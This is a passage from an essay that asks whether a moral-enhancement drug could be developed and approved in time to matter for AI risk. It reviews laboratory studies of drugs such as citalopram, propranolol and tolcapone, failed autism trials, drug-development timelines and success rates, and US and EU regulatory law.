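Harris and a colleague, Sarah Chan, raised a similar worry about the 2010 experiment. They asked whether the passenger who overpowered the bomber on the flight to Detroit would have done so if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation*, a defence of enhancement research, replies that the experiment concerned harm to innocent people in cases where people often disagree about what is right, whereas nearly everyone agrees that the passenger was right. The reply is fair given the evidence, but the evidence can't settle the question because Crockett's volunteers never had to hurt an attacker.

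The second half of the 2015 study tested levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, another signalling chemical. Among 86 volunteers, those who took a single 150 mg dose chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than those on placebo and, unlike the placebo group, did not spare the stranger more than themselves. Levodopa is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, so a widely used medicine may make people slightly less considerate.

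### Propranolol and racial bias

Propranolol slows the heart by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and also dampens emotional responses in the brain. In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012) gave 18 white volunteers the drug and 18 a placebo. One of the researchers was Savulescu, a leading proponent of moral enhancement, and such proponents have rarely helped to test a candidate drug.

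The volunteers took the implicit association test, which requires people to sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In some rounds white faces share a key with positive words, and in others black faces do. People who are slower in the second kind of round score higher for implicit bias. The average score was 1.02 on placebo and 0.26 on propranolol. Volunteers on propranolol and those on placebo did not differ in how warmly they said they felt towards each race.

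A follow-up by Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2015), *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, gave weaker support. It repeated the test with 40 volunteers after a brain scan. The scores were 0.81 on placebo and 0.46 on propranolol, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. Many of the same researchers ran both studies, so a larger study by a different group is still needed.

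It is also unclear what the drug changed. Chris Chambers of Cardiff University told the Science Media Centre that it might have altered automatic responses in general, or simply lowered the heart rate. In their 2012 paper, Terbeck and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with nadolol, a similar drug that acts mainly outside the brain. If nadolol works as well, the effect comes from calming the body. They also said that they did not know whether the effect would last through continued treatment or appear outside the laboratory.

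### Tolcapone and equal shares

Tolcapone slows the breakdown of dopamine, particularly in the front of the brain. In *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015) gave 35 volunteers tolcapone on one visit and a placebo on another, to compare each person's choices with and without the drug. On each visit, the volunteers divided tokens between themselves and a stranger who had no say in the split.

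The value of a token varied from round to round, which allowed the researchers to distinguish generosity from a preference for equality. Suppose a player has 40 tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $3 if given away. A player who wants equality gives ten, so that both people end up with $30. Someone who wants the stranger to do well gives more, because each $1 they give up brings the stranger $3.

Tolcapone reduced the average gap between the player's money and the stranger's from $87.08 to $80.16, about 8%. Giving fell from $48.03 to $45.66, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap shrank both when the player came out ahead and when the stranger did, so some of the added equality came from players keeping more for themselves. Whether that counts as a moral improvement depends on whether you value fairness or kindness more.

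Other dopamine drugs have had different effects. *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* (Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested pramipexole, which imitates dopamine. According to a review in *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, women who took it shared less with people close to them but more with people they hardly knew. The same review describes a trial of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine. When sharing with people close to them, women on amisulpride gave less and men gave more.

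A drug that evened out sympathy, as in the pramipexole result, would answer Persson and Savulescu's complaint about favouritism, but few people would volunteer to take one that made them care less about their own children.

### What happened in large trials

Drugs for social behaviour have come closest to approval in autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication. *Intranasal Oxytocin in Pediatric Populations* reviews 15 placebo-controlled trials in children. Fourteen were small, with between 18 and 87 participants. The other, published by Linmarie Sikich and colleagues in 2021, had 290 children and adolescents. After 24 weeks, oxytocin had not improved their social functioning significantly more than placebo.

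A smaller trial had a similar outcome. In *The effect of oxytocin nasal spray on social interaction in young children*, 87 autistic children aged 3 to 12 took oxytocin or placebo twice a day for twelve weeks. The drug had no overall effect on their carers' ratings on the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about everyday social behaviour. Children aged 3 to 5 seemed to benefit on that scale, but not on clinicians' ratings or any other measure. This may be a real effect in young children or a chance result, which is more likely when researchers test several groups and measures.

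Balovaptan is a more useful comparison for a purpose-built enhancer, because it was a new molecule with a specific target. It blocks the V1a receptor, through which the hormone vasopressin acts on nerve cells. Vasopressin resembles oxytocin, and there was evidence from rodents and people that it influences social behaviour. An earlier V1a blocker had also improved autistic adults' performance on eye-tracking and emotion-recognition tests, according to *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism*. The Swiss company Roche had better reasons for choosing this target than anyone now has for choosing a target for a drug to improve moral behaviour.

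In the phase 2 trial, 223 autistic men took one of three doses of balovaptan or a placebo for twelve weeks. Scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale, the main measure, improved in every group, including the placebo group, so the trial gave no evidence that the drug caused the improvement. Some secondary measures were more encouraging, and Roche went ahead with phase 3.

That trial ran from August 2018 to March 2020 at 46 sites in Europe and North America. Autistic adults took 10 mg of balovaptan or a placebo every day for 24 weeks, according to *Anxiety, repetitive and restricted behaviors and interests, and social communication*. The trial's main goal was to show that the drug improved social communication, and the review *Vasopressin 1a Receptor Antagonists for Pathological Aggression* reports that the trial failed to show this.

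These failures are only indirect evidence about moral enhancement. Autism is not a moral defect, and a person who finds conversation or facial expressions hard to follow can still be scrupulously fair. The trials measured social communication, not honesty, altruism or restraint. Many participants were children, and autistic people may respond to a drug differently from other people. Oxytocin could fail in every autism trial and still make distrustful men more trusting. A success in autism would not have shown that the drug improved anyone's morals, either.

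The trials are better evidence of how far a promising experiment is from a useful treatment. They tested months of daily use instead of one dose, and relied on ratings of everyday life instead of a laboratory task. Ratings are particularly hard to interpret because people who hope for an improvement tend to report one. The 87-child trial gave every child a placebo for the first three weeks so that this effect could wear off before the comparison began. A trial of moral enhancement would probably need a similar step, since volunteers and their families would be looking for signs of better behaviour.

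### Existing medicines and new molecules

All four candidates tested in healthy volunteers are existing medicines, so chemists already know how to make them and doctors know what they do to patients at normal doses. A developer repurposing one could therefore go more or less directly to a trial in which healthy people take it for weeks or months, roughly equivalent to phase 2. The developer would still need to choose a measure of moral behaviour and show that the effect persists with repeated use.

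The existing safety evidence from patients does not fully apply to healthy people. Tolcapone can damage the liver, so Sáez and colleagues tested their volunteers' blood before giving them even one dose. That risk may be acceptable to a patient with Parkinson's disease, but it is much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to share more equally. Citalopram and propranolol have longer records and milder risks, so they are easier to imagine as enhancers.

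So many people take citalopram and propranolol that someone would probably have noticed if daily citalopram made patients strikingly kinder or propranolol freed them from prejudice. But changes as small as those found in the laboratory could easily go unnoticed, and depression or heart disease may also affect patients' behaviour. Researchers could compare patients before and after they start treatment, which would be quicker and cheaper than a new trial but less conclusive.

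University researchers ran the four main experiments to learn how the brain produces social behaviour, not to develop a product. The same is true of a large oxytocin study in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen. Its stated purpose is to replicate an earlier study, and its main outcome is the amount of money an investor sends in a trust game. A company seeking approval would also have to show that such an outcome matters in people's lives.

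Brain stimulation uses electric currents or magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the brain. It would take a different regulatory route from a drug because the FDA regulates the equipment as a medical device. People usually need repeated sessions, so it would be harder than a pill to deliver to large numbers.

A new molecule would start at a much earlier stage, because its designers would first need a biological target, and nobody has established one for moral behaviour. Studies of the existing drugs have not identified one. Citalopram increases serotonin at many receptors, and Crockett's experiments can't show which of them matters. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a review, describes a long and unresolved debate about how serotonin makes people avoid unpleasant outcomes. Declerck's team writes that researchers can't make accurate predictions about oxytocin because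 they don't understand well enough how, why and when it works.

Levodopa and tolcapone both increase dopamine, but levodopa made people less considerate of a stranger's pain, while tolcapone made them divide money more equally. Sáez and colleagues suggest that the steady background level of dopamine may affect behaviour differently from short bursts, or that the effect depends on which part of the brain a drug reaches. They propose a test with methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. Like tolcapone, it raises the background level, but it acts mainly deep in the brain rather than in the outer layer. If methylphenidate also made people more egalitarian, the background level would be the better explanation. Even then, chemists would have to find a molecule that changed that level without disturbing movement, motivation and the other functions that depend on dopamine.

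Getting a molecule to its target can also take years. The first V1a blockers, from the French company Sanofi, did not reach the brain when swallowed, so they were no use for changing behaviour. Later compounds do, including SRX246 from Azevan Pharmaceuticals, which has been in phase 2 trials for intermittent explosive disorder, a condition that causes sudden outbursts of aggression, and for irritability in Huntington's disease. Of the new molecules, SRX246 is probably the closest to a moral enhancer. But a drug that prevents outbursts of temper would do little about harm that people plan calmly or cause through carelessness, which are the more likely ways for someone running an AI company to cause a catastrophe.

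## How long trials take and how many drugs fail

Anyone designing a new moral enhancer today would have to begin with basic research, because nobody has established a biological target for moral behaviour. We have no good way to estimate how long that research would take. Taking a drug from idea to market then requires another 14 years on average, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). Trials in people and the regulator's review take eight to ten of those years, which leaves four to six for finding a compound and testing it in animals.

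### Before the first human trial

Chemists usually start by screening a large collection of molecules for "hits", the few that act on the target. They develop the best hits into a small number of "leads", then alter these to make them stronger, safer, better absorbed and, for a drug that acts on behaviour, able to reach the brain.

*Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) cites a 2010 model based on data from 13 large companies and from the drug maker Eli Lilly. In that model, 80% of projects with a target find a hit, 75% of those produce a lead, and 85% of leads become compounds ready for safety tests. Together, these rates mean that about 51% of projects with a target produce a compound ready for safety tests.

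Preclinical safety tests usually involve two species, one of them a rodent. Researchers give the animals increasing doses, look for damage to organs and genes, and work out a safe starting dose for people. Short animal studies are enough to support a short human trial. If people will take a drug for years, the company also needs animal studies that last many months and usually a cancer study in rodents. The cancer study takes about two years but can run alongside the human trials.

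In the 2010 model, 69% of compounds pass the preclinical stage, so about 35% of projects that begin with a target reach human trials. In a later analysis of more than 50,000 projects, also cited by Kimmitt and Vieira, preclinical success was only 10.5% from 2010 to 2013. Some of the difference probably comes from where each study starts counting, and the later one also included universities and small firms. Universities and other non-commercial institutions had higher failure rates than companies at nearly every stage, which is discouraging for moral enhancement because almost all the research so far has come from universities.

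Animal studies also test whether a treatment works. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, traced 367 treatments back to their first published animal study. Among those with at least ten years of history, half reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval. Treatments that reached a human study took a median of five years to get there.

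None of the 16 mental health treatments in that group won approval. This is weaker evidence against psychiatric drugs than it looks, because a 5% approval rate would still give a 44% chance of no approvals among 16 treatments (0.95^16).

### The three phases of human trials

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, gives the newest detailed success rates for human trials. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each drug once per condition. The table combines its success rates with typical trial sizes and rough durations, which include the wait before the next stage.

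| Stage | Participants | Duration | Programmes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | about 1.5 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 100 to 300 | about 2.5 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 2.5 to 3 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | none | 1 to 1.5 years | 91.8% |

The likelihood of approval is the product of the four success rates:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

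In phase 1, the first volunteers take a dose that is probably too low to do anything. If they stay well, the next group takes a higher dose, and so on. Researchers also measure how quickly the body absorbs the drug and gets rid of it. Phase 1 volunteers are usually healthy, as are the people who would take a moral enhancer, so researchers could add tests of moral behaviour, such as a trust game or a choice about electric shocks, and perhaps drop a useless compound early. But phase 1 trials have so few volunteers that these tests would detect only a large effect.

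Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Researchers also compare doses in this phase, as Roche did with balovaptan. A company that picks the wrong dose or measure in phase 2 may carry the mistake into a much more expensive trial.

Even phase 3 trials, which are meant to confirm the benefit and catch less common harms, can miss some of those harms. If none of the n people who take a drug suffers a particular harm, the true risk could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So a trial in which 1,000 people take the drug without suffering that harm can't rule out that it affects one person in 400. If a million healthy people then took the drug, 2,500 of them could be harmed.

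Much of the time in these phases is spent finding participants and waiting between trials. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA (2025), a company that runs trials and analyses data on them, put the total gap between trials at about 17 months per programme in 2024. It had reached 32 months during the pandemic. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gap grew by three months in 2025.

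### From the first human test to approval

The best evidence on the whole clinical period comes from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers the 440 drugs with an active ingredient new to the market that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. For the 405 drugs whose records showed when clinical development began, the median time from the first human test to authorisation was 8.3 years, and some took more than 20.

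Brown and colleagues also estimated how much various factors changed the time, including the FDA programmes that speed up some drugs. After adjusting for these factors, they estimated that a typical drug takes 9.1 years (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 10.0). Both figures already include the regulator's review. Drugs that needed more than one round of review took about 1.8 years longer overall.

These figures only count drugs that succeeded, so the time until any compound works may be much longer. Suppose a company's first candidate fails at the end of phase 2, after four years, and the company only then starts human trials of a second. Even if the second succeeds in the median time, approval comes more than 12 years after the first trial began. Companies can avoid some of this delay by testing several compounds at once, if they have several worth testing.

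More recent approvals took about as long. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues found a median of about eight years from the start of phase 1 to the first approval anywhere in the world, for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 drugs. In most fields, a drug at the 25th percentile took five to seven years, and one at the 75th often took 11 or 12.

IQVIA's own yearly measure is somewhat longer. Applied Clinical Trials reports that it fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025. The increase makes it hard to argue that trials have been getting faster recently. It doesn't show that Brown and colleagues were wrong, because IQVIA's measure may include planning, start-up and closing work that the time from phase 1 to approval leaves out.

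### Why the likelihood of approval fell

People in the industry often say that one drug in ten succeeds. The number comes from a 2014 paper that found a 10.4% likelihood of approval between 2003 and 2011. Updates from the same database, Biomedtracker, gave 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in Chancellor's paper of April 2024. The last figure covers the ten years to 2023, though people sometimes describe it as the success rate in 2024.

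Most of the fall happened in phase 1. In the 2014 paper, 64% of programmes passed that phase. If 64% still did, and later stages had today's success rates, the likelihood of approval would be about 9%. Chancellor's explanation is that phase 1 used to be mainly a safety check, whereas companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs of benefit, so they abandon weak drugs sooner. That is a sensible way to save money, and on its own it wouldn't mean drugs have become worse.

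But success in phases 2 and 3 has fallen too. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs and that new ones must compete with more existing treatments. Cancer drugs, which now make up a larger share of programmes, have only a 4.7% likelihood of approval. The decline may have stopped for now, as Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates did not change in the latest year.

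Schuhmacher and colleagues found a much higher approval rate, 14.3%. They studied 18 large companies that tested 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals. The 14.3% is the average of the companies' separate rates, which ranged from 8% to 23%. Pooling all the drugs gives 13.1%. They counted each drug once, as a success if the FDA approved it for any condition, while Chancellor counted each condition separately.

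Chancellor's method fits a moral enhancer better, because Schuhmacher and colleagues would count a compound as a success if it failed to make anyone kinder but won approval for migraine. Such a drug would be no use for Persson and Savulescu's purpose. But 6.7% may be too low for a moral enhancer, since it includes many programmes that companies dropped for commercial reasons, and a government paying for the drug might carry on with it.

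### Drugs for the brain

Older figures support brain drugs' reputation for slow trials and a high failure rate. Scientific American's *A Dearth of New Meds* reports that human trials of brain drugs took 8.1 years on average, over two years longer than the average for all drugs. Only 8.2% of brain drugs that entered human trials reached the market, compared with 15% of drugs overall.

*CNS Drugs Take 20% Longer to Develop and 38% Longer to Approve* (2018), a later comparison from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD), covers the 509 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2017. Of these, 57 were for the central nervous system (CNS). The percentages in the title are averages for the whole period, and the difference in development time changed greatly within it. Clinical development took 36% longer for CNS drugs than for other drugs among those approved in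 2000–05 and 41% longer in 2006–11, but 6% less time in 2012–17 (Tufts CSDD, 2018).

There were few brain drugs in each period, and Myers (2022), in *CNS Drugs Take Longer to Develop, Win Approval*, notes that the improvement could be a trend or an anomaly. Brown and colleagues also found only modest differences between most types of drug, though antivirals were faster. Among brain drugs, trials and review took an average of 8.2 years for antipsychotics and 12.6 years for multiple sclerosis treatments. A drug for moral behaviour seems closer to an antipsychotic, so the median of 8.3 years for all drugs is a reasonable starting point.

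The likelihood of approval has also changed. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* puts it at 6.2% for psychiatric drugs in 2006–2015, compared with 9.6% for all drugs. Only 24% of psychiatric drugs passed phase 2, the lowest share of the 14 disease areas. In Chancellor's data for 2014–2023, the likelihood of approval was 8.8% for psychiatry, 5.3% for neurology and 6.7% overall. Cancer drugs lower the overall figure, so psychiatry would compare less favourably if they were excluded.

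A moral enhancer would face all of the several old difficulties that remain in developing psychiatric drugs. *Advancements in Drug Repurposing* points out that animals are poor models of psychiatric illness because their brains differ so much from human brains in structure and function. A rat will sometimes free a trapped companion, which may be a sign of empathy, but it can't keep a promise against its own interests or worry about people who haven't been born. A company could easily spend years on a compound that makes rats more sociable and then find that it has no moral effect on people.

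Measurement is another difficulty. A doctor can check a blood pressure drug with a cuff, but psychiatric trials mostly depend on what patients and clinicians report, and two clinicians may score the same patient differently. This makes trials larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of significance, a trial that compares two groups needs roughly

n = 16/d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread between people). An effect of 0.4 needs 100 people per group. If half the variation in the ratings is measurement error, the same drug appears to have an effect of only 0.28 and the trial needs 200.

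By this formula, the 2005 oxytocin study, with 29 investors in each group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or larger. Antidepressants typically beat placebo by about 0.3, and detecting an effect that small requires nearly 180 people per group. There is little reason to expect a drug for moral behaviour to have a larger effect than antidepressants do.

The placebo response can also make a drug's effect harder to detect. People in psychiatric trials often improve on placebo because they expect to, because staff give them attention, or because they joined when they were at their worst. Suppose questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of ten points, and people improve by ten points on a drug and six on placebo. The drug's effect is then 0.4 standard deviations. If the placebo group improves by eight points instead, but the drug group still improves by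 only ten because the questionnaire leaves little room for higher scores, the effect falls to 0.2 and the trial needs 400 people per group instead of 100. Volunteers for a moral enhancement trial may well score near the top of any questionnaire about decency before treatment begins.

Careful early trials help with some of these problems. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the European Medicines Agency reviewed applications for brain drugs and found that nearly all programmes with problems in early development also had problems in their confirmatory trials, compared with 55% of programmes without early problems. A developer who rushed phase 2 to get a drug approved before the main period of AI risk would probably raise the risk of problems in the confirmatory trials.

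### How long a change in character takes to show

Crockett's volunteers made their choices about electric shocks within hours of a single dose of citalopram. To claim that a drug had changed someone's character, researchers would need to show that the person behaved differently for months in ordinary life, including when nobody was watching.

A single dose can't show this, partly because the brain adapts. When people take a drug every day, nerve cells may change the number or sensitivity of their receptors, and the drug's effect can fade, grow or change in kind. Antidepressants such as citalopram raise serotonin within hours but usually take weeks to relieve depression. So citalopram's effect on the first day is a poor guide to its effect in the sixth month, which could even be the opposite.

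Volunteers who believe they have taken a drug that makes them kinder may also behave well for a few weeks, whatever was in the pill, before their enthusiasm wears off. The situations that matter most are rare, too. Few people get the chance to cover up a serious safety problem in any given month, so a short trial would mostly record small acts of politeness and generosity.

A trial can't finish until the last person to join has completed follow-up, so the follow-up period sets a minimum length for the trial. If enrolment takes 16 months and each person takes part for 24 weeks, as in the balovaptan phase 3 trial, the trial lasts about 22 months. If each person takes part for two years, it lasts 40 months. Using two-year follow-up in both phase 2 and phase 3 would therefore add about three years to the programme. Recruiting more people would make the results more precise, but researchers would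 still have to wait just as long to learn what happens in the second year.

If the aim were a change that persists after people stop taking the drug, researchers would need to keep observing participants after the last dose. Most proposals don't require a lasting change, since people could keep taking the drug.

A company could avoid much of the delay by claiming only a short-term effect. A pill that someone takes before an important decision only has to work for a few hours, and trials could test that in days. Board members could take it before deciding whether to release a new AI model. It would do little for the hundreds of smaller decisions about testing, staffing and secrecy that people at an AI company make over several years, unless they took it every day, which would again raise questions about long-term use.

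### Repurposing an existing drug

Repurposing avoids much of this work. A drug's original developers have already done much of the research on its safety, dosage and mechanism, as *Repurposing Drugs to Treat Heart and Brain Illness* explains. A company that chose citalopram or propranolol could skip the search for a compound, nearly all the animal work and most or all of phase 1. It would still need to complete phases 2 and 3 and a regulator's review for the new use.

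By the figures above, this saves four to six years before human trials and about 18 months of phase 1. Subtracting the 18 months from Brown and colleagues' median of 8.3 years leaves nearly seven years from the start of phase 2 to approval. If phases 2 and 3 each had two years of follow-up, the total would be closer to ten years.

Reusing an approved drug saves less time if the new use needs a different dose, a different form of the drug or different patients. Doctors mostly inject oxytocin during or just after childbirth, and that use provides little evidence about the safety of a nasal spray that men take every day for years. Researchers would need to study tolcapone's risk to the liver again in healthy people, and that risk might end the project.

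Repurposing a drug saves time more than it raises the chance of approval. If a drug were certain to pass phase 1 and then did as well as the average new drug, its likelihood of approval would be 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918, or about 14%. That is twice the usual figure, but it is probably too high. Trial records since 2001 show that repurposed drugs pass phase 1 more often than other drugs, but fail more often in phases 2 and 3 and are less likely to be approved overall. Because trials of repurposed drugs are relatively cheap to start, researchers may start them with a weaker idea of why the drug should work.

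*Current Status of COVID-19 Therapies and Drug Repositioning Applications* cites success rates for repurposed drugs from 9% to 67%, depending on how similar the new use is to the old one. Using a blood pressure drug to increase racial fairness is a much bigger change than using a depression drug to treat anxiety, so a moral enhancer belongs near the bottom of the range.

Promising animal results have not made drugs much less likely to fail in human trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* looked at 83 drugs that went from rodent studies of acute injury to human trials. Regulators had approved 29 of them, including statins and the antibiotic minocycline, for some other condition but not for the injury studied. Only three were new drugs approved for the use tested in animals.

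An existing drug has an advantage that these approval rates don't reflect, because doctors could start prescribing it off-label after a good phase 2 result, while phase 3 was still going on. A phase 2 trial of daily citalopram could report in about two and a half years, or perhaps four with long follow-up. But doctors would then be relying on evidence from a few hundred people, and nearly half of the drugs that enter phase 3 still fail.

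## What a regulator could approve it for

A company with good trial results would still have to tell the regulator what its drug is for, and ordinary selfishness is not a medical condition. Regulators do approve a few drugs for people who are not ill. Those drugs mainly benefit the people who take them, whereas a moral enhancer would mainly benefit others.

### The definition of a drug in the United States

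US law leaves room for such a drug. The definition in GPO's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2011), an official edition of the statute, covers articles meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as well as articles other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Congress added the second clause in 1938 because some products intended as drugs did not meet the disease requirement, as an appeals court explained in an opinion published by Justia. Slimming remedies were one example, since the law did not then treat obesity as a disease.

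A pill that acts on serotonin to make people less willing to hurt others would clearly fall under the 1938 clause. The company would have to show that the pill was safe and had the effect claimed on its label, and neither requirement depends on treating a disease. The FDA's labelling rules are stricter, because they require companies to name the "recognized disease or condition" that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses. But the FDA has approved drugs to prevent pregnancy and smooth frown lines, so it could probably approve a moral enhancer if it thought the benefit was real, though it would not have to accept generosity in a trust game as a benefit.

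Brain stimulation would not avoid the problem, because the definition of a medical device in GovInfo's text of the same statute contains the same clause about the structure and functions of the body.

### The narrower European definition

The European Union's definition of a medicine looks just as broad, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the word "modifying" in it narrowly. The definition covers a substance that a company presents as treating or preventing disease, or one that people may take "with a view to restoring, correcting or modifying physiological functions". The wording of the second part seems to cover a moral enhancer, because the drug would modify how the brain works.

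The first important case concerned the owner of a German shop called All About Hemp. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-358/13, D*, he sold packets of "air freshener" containing synthetic cannabinoids, which customers smoked to get high. Prosecutors charged him under medicines law, and a court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months. On appeal, Germany's highest criminal court had to decide whether a substance that only makes people high is a medicine. Some German judges and commentators thought any pharmacological change to the body was enough, while others thought the change had to be an improvement.

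The Court of Justice took the second view on July 10, 2014, in joined cases C-358/13 and C-181/14. It ruled that a substance is not a medicine if it merely modifies physiological functions without any immediate or long-term benefit to health. But the herbal mixtures in these cases were also harmful, and people took them solely to become intoxicated, according to IDPC's *EU Court of Justice finds that mixtures of herbs containing synthetic cannabinoids* (2014). The court might have ruled differently on a harmless drug that made people fairer.

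A later ruling, the Court of Justice's *M2Beaute Cosmetics* (2022), makes that less likely. A German company sold an eyelash serum as a cosmetic, but the national regulator said it was a medicine. The court held that a product can be a medicine even if its users have no disease, but only if it has at least a potential use against a "recognised pathological condition". Improving someone's appearance, and so their self-esteem, is not enough unless doing so treats such a condition.

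If higher self-esteem doesn't count as a health benefit by itself, greater fairness probably doesn't either. Citalopram and propranolol would still be medicines, because they already treat recognised conditions, but their makers would need evidence of therapeutic benefit to add a new use. A new molecule with no medical use might not count as a medicine, in which case the European Medicines Agency (EMA) would have no basis for recommending its approval. Laws on product safety and psychoactive substances might also prevent the company from selling it as a consumer product.

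In *Cassella-med* (2025), the Court of Justice repeated that "medicinal product" should have a broad meaning. But the case was about a product for bladder infections, so it did not weaken the requirement of a health benefit.

The EU has just replaced its medicines legislation. The new law comes into force on December 23, 2026, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal kept almost the same definition of a medicine, so the reform is unlikely to help a drug that improves moral behaviour get approved.

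### Drugs for people who are not ill

The best precedents are contraceptives and cosmetic drugs. In each of these American examples, the drug first won approval for a medical condition:

| Drug | First approved use | Later approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Enovid, the first contraceptive pill | Menstrual disorders, 1957 | Contraception, 1960 |
| Botulinum toxin | Eye muscle disorders, 1989 | Frown lines, 2002 |
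| Bimatoprost | Glaucoma, 2001 | Sparse eyelashes, 2008 |

The later approvals took between three and 13 years. Enovid's was the fastest, but it came before 1962, when Congress changed the law to let the FDA require proof of effectiveness, so a company today could not count on such a quick approval.

These drugs also had benefits that were easy to check, since a doctor can test for pregnancy or compare photographs of a forehead. Preventing pregnancy spares the user a medical risk. The frown-line treatment is a better precedent for a moral enhancer, because frown lines do no physical harm and the FDA still accepted their removal as a benefit. But people who want smoother foreheads can judge for themselves whether the treatment is worth the risk, whereas someone who took a moral enhancer would be accepting a risk mostly for the sake of others.

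### Weighing benefit against risk

Regulators tolerate serious side effects in a cancer drug because the disease is worse, but a healthy person has no illness to outweigh the harm. Citalopram often causes nausea and sexual problems, which many people with depression accept in return for relief. Those side effects would be harder to justify in a healthy executive, for whom the benefit might be demanding a little more money before giving a stranger an electric shock.

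Some moral effects could leave the user worse off. If oxytocin makes a distrustful man hand over 15% more money and the other player keeps it, the drug has benefited only the other player. The FDA sometimes considers people other than the patient, for instance when it weighs the risk that others will misuse an opioid. Vaccines also protect people who have not had them, but they usually protect the recipient too, and a trial can count the infections they prevent.

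Persson and Savulescu's strongest reason for moral enhancement is that it might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Even a tiny reduction could justify considerable side effects if the catastrophe would kill billions. But no trial could measure that reduction, so a regulator would have to approve the drug for smaller benefits, such as less aggression at home or greater honesty at work.

### How many people must take it first

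The main international guideline on safety data for long-term drugs is called E1. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on it through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out what it expects for drugs that people will take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening:

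- about 1,500 people who have taken the drug for any length of time
- 300 to 600 who have taken it for six months
- 100 who have taken it for at least a year.

These figures still apply. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* lists the guideline as current. CIOMS, an international organisation for medical research, describes it in *Long-term safety of medicinal products* (2025) as the only guidance on how many people must take a drug before approval. CIOMS thinks the guideline needs updating because it contains little about harms that appear after approval.

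Regulators apply the guideline's numbers with some flexibility. Medicines for long-term use that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010 had been tested on a median of about 2,300 people, but roughly a fifth of these medicines fell short of the guideline.

Following 100 people for a year could miss a serious harm that affects up to 3% of users. According to E1, trials are not expected to detect harms that affect fewer than one person in 1,000.

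It does list situations in which regulators may want more data, including when a drug's benefit is small, when it helps only a fraction of those who take it (as with preventive treatments for healthy people), and when its benefit is uncertain because trials used an indirect measure. All three apply to a moral enhancer. The laboratory effects are small, few users would be in a position to prevent a disaster, and the trials would use games and questionnaires in place of important decisions.

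Vaccines show how large such trials can become. After an early rotavirus vaccine caused bowel obstruction in about one in 10,000 infants, the makers of its two main successors each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. The FDA might ask for far fewer people in a trial of a moral enhancer, but even 10,000 would be more than three times as many as in a large phase 3 trial.

The basic requirement of a year's treatment would add little time. A company can submit its application with six months of data and send the 12-month data later, though the FDA needs them before approval. In a phase 3 trial that takes 16 months to enrol, the first 100 people would have finished their year long before the last to join reached six months.

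A year may still be too short for a drug that acts on the brain. CIOMS gives the example of antipsychotics, which block dopamine. If a patient takes them for a long time, the brain can respond by producing more dopamine receptors, leading to involuntary movements. Long-term use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can cause dependence. A developer of a dopamine-based moral enhancer would have to look for similar effects, and regulators might require several years of follow-up.

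### The standard review

After a company applies, the FDA spends the first 60 days checking that the application is complete. Its specialists then examine the trial data, the animal studies and the manufacturing process, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. For a difficult decision, the agency can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, though it does not have to follow their advice.

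The FDA aims to decide on a new molecule within ten months of its initial check of the application, or about a year after the company applies. For a new use of an existing drug, it aims to decide within ten months of the application. If it refuses, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Reviewing a major resubmission usually takes another six months, on top of the time the company needs to collect new evidence.

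In the EU, the scientific assessment takes up to 210 days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions. The Commission then makes the final decision, so the whole process usually takes over a year. The new law should cut the 210 days to 180, according to JD Supra, a legal news site, but saving a month would not matter much in a programme that takes eight years.

### Who can use the faster programmes

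The FDA has four main programmes for promising drugs, and all of them generally require a serious condition:

| Programme | What the company gains | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
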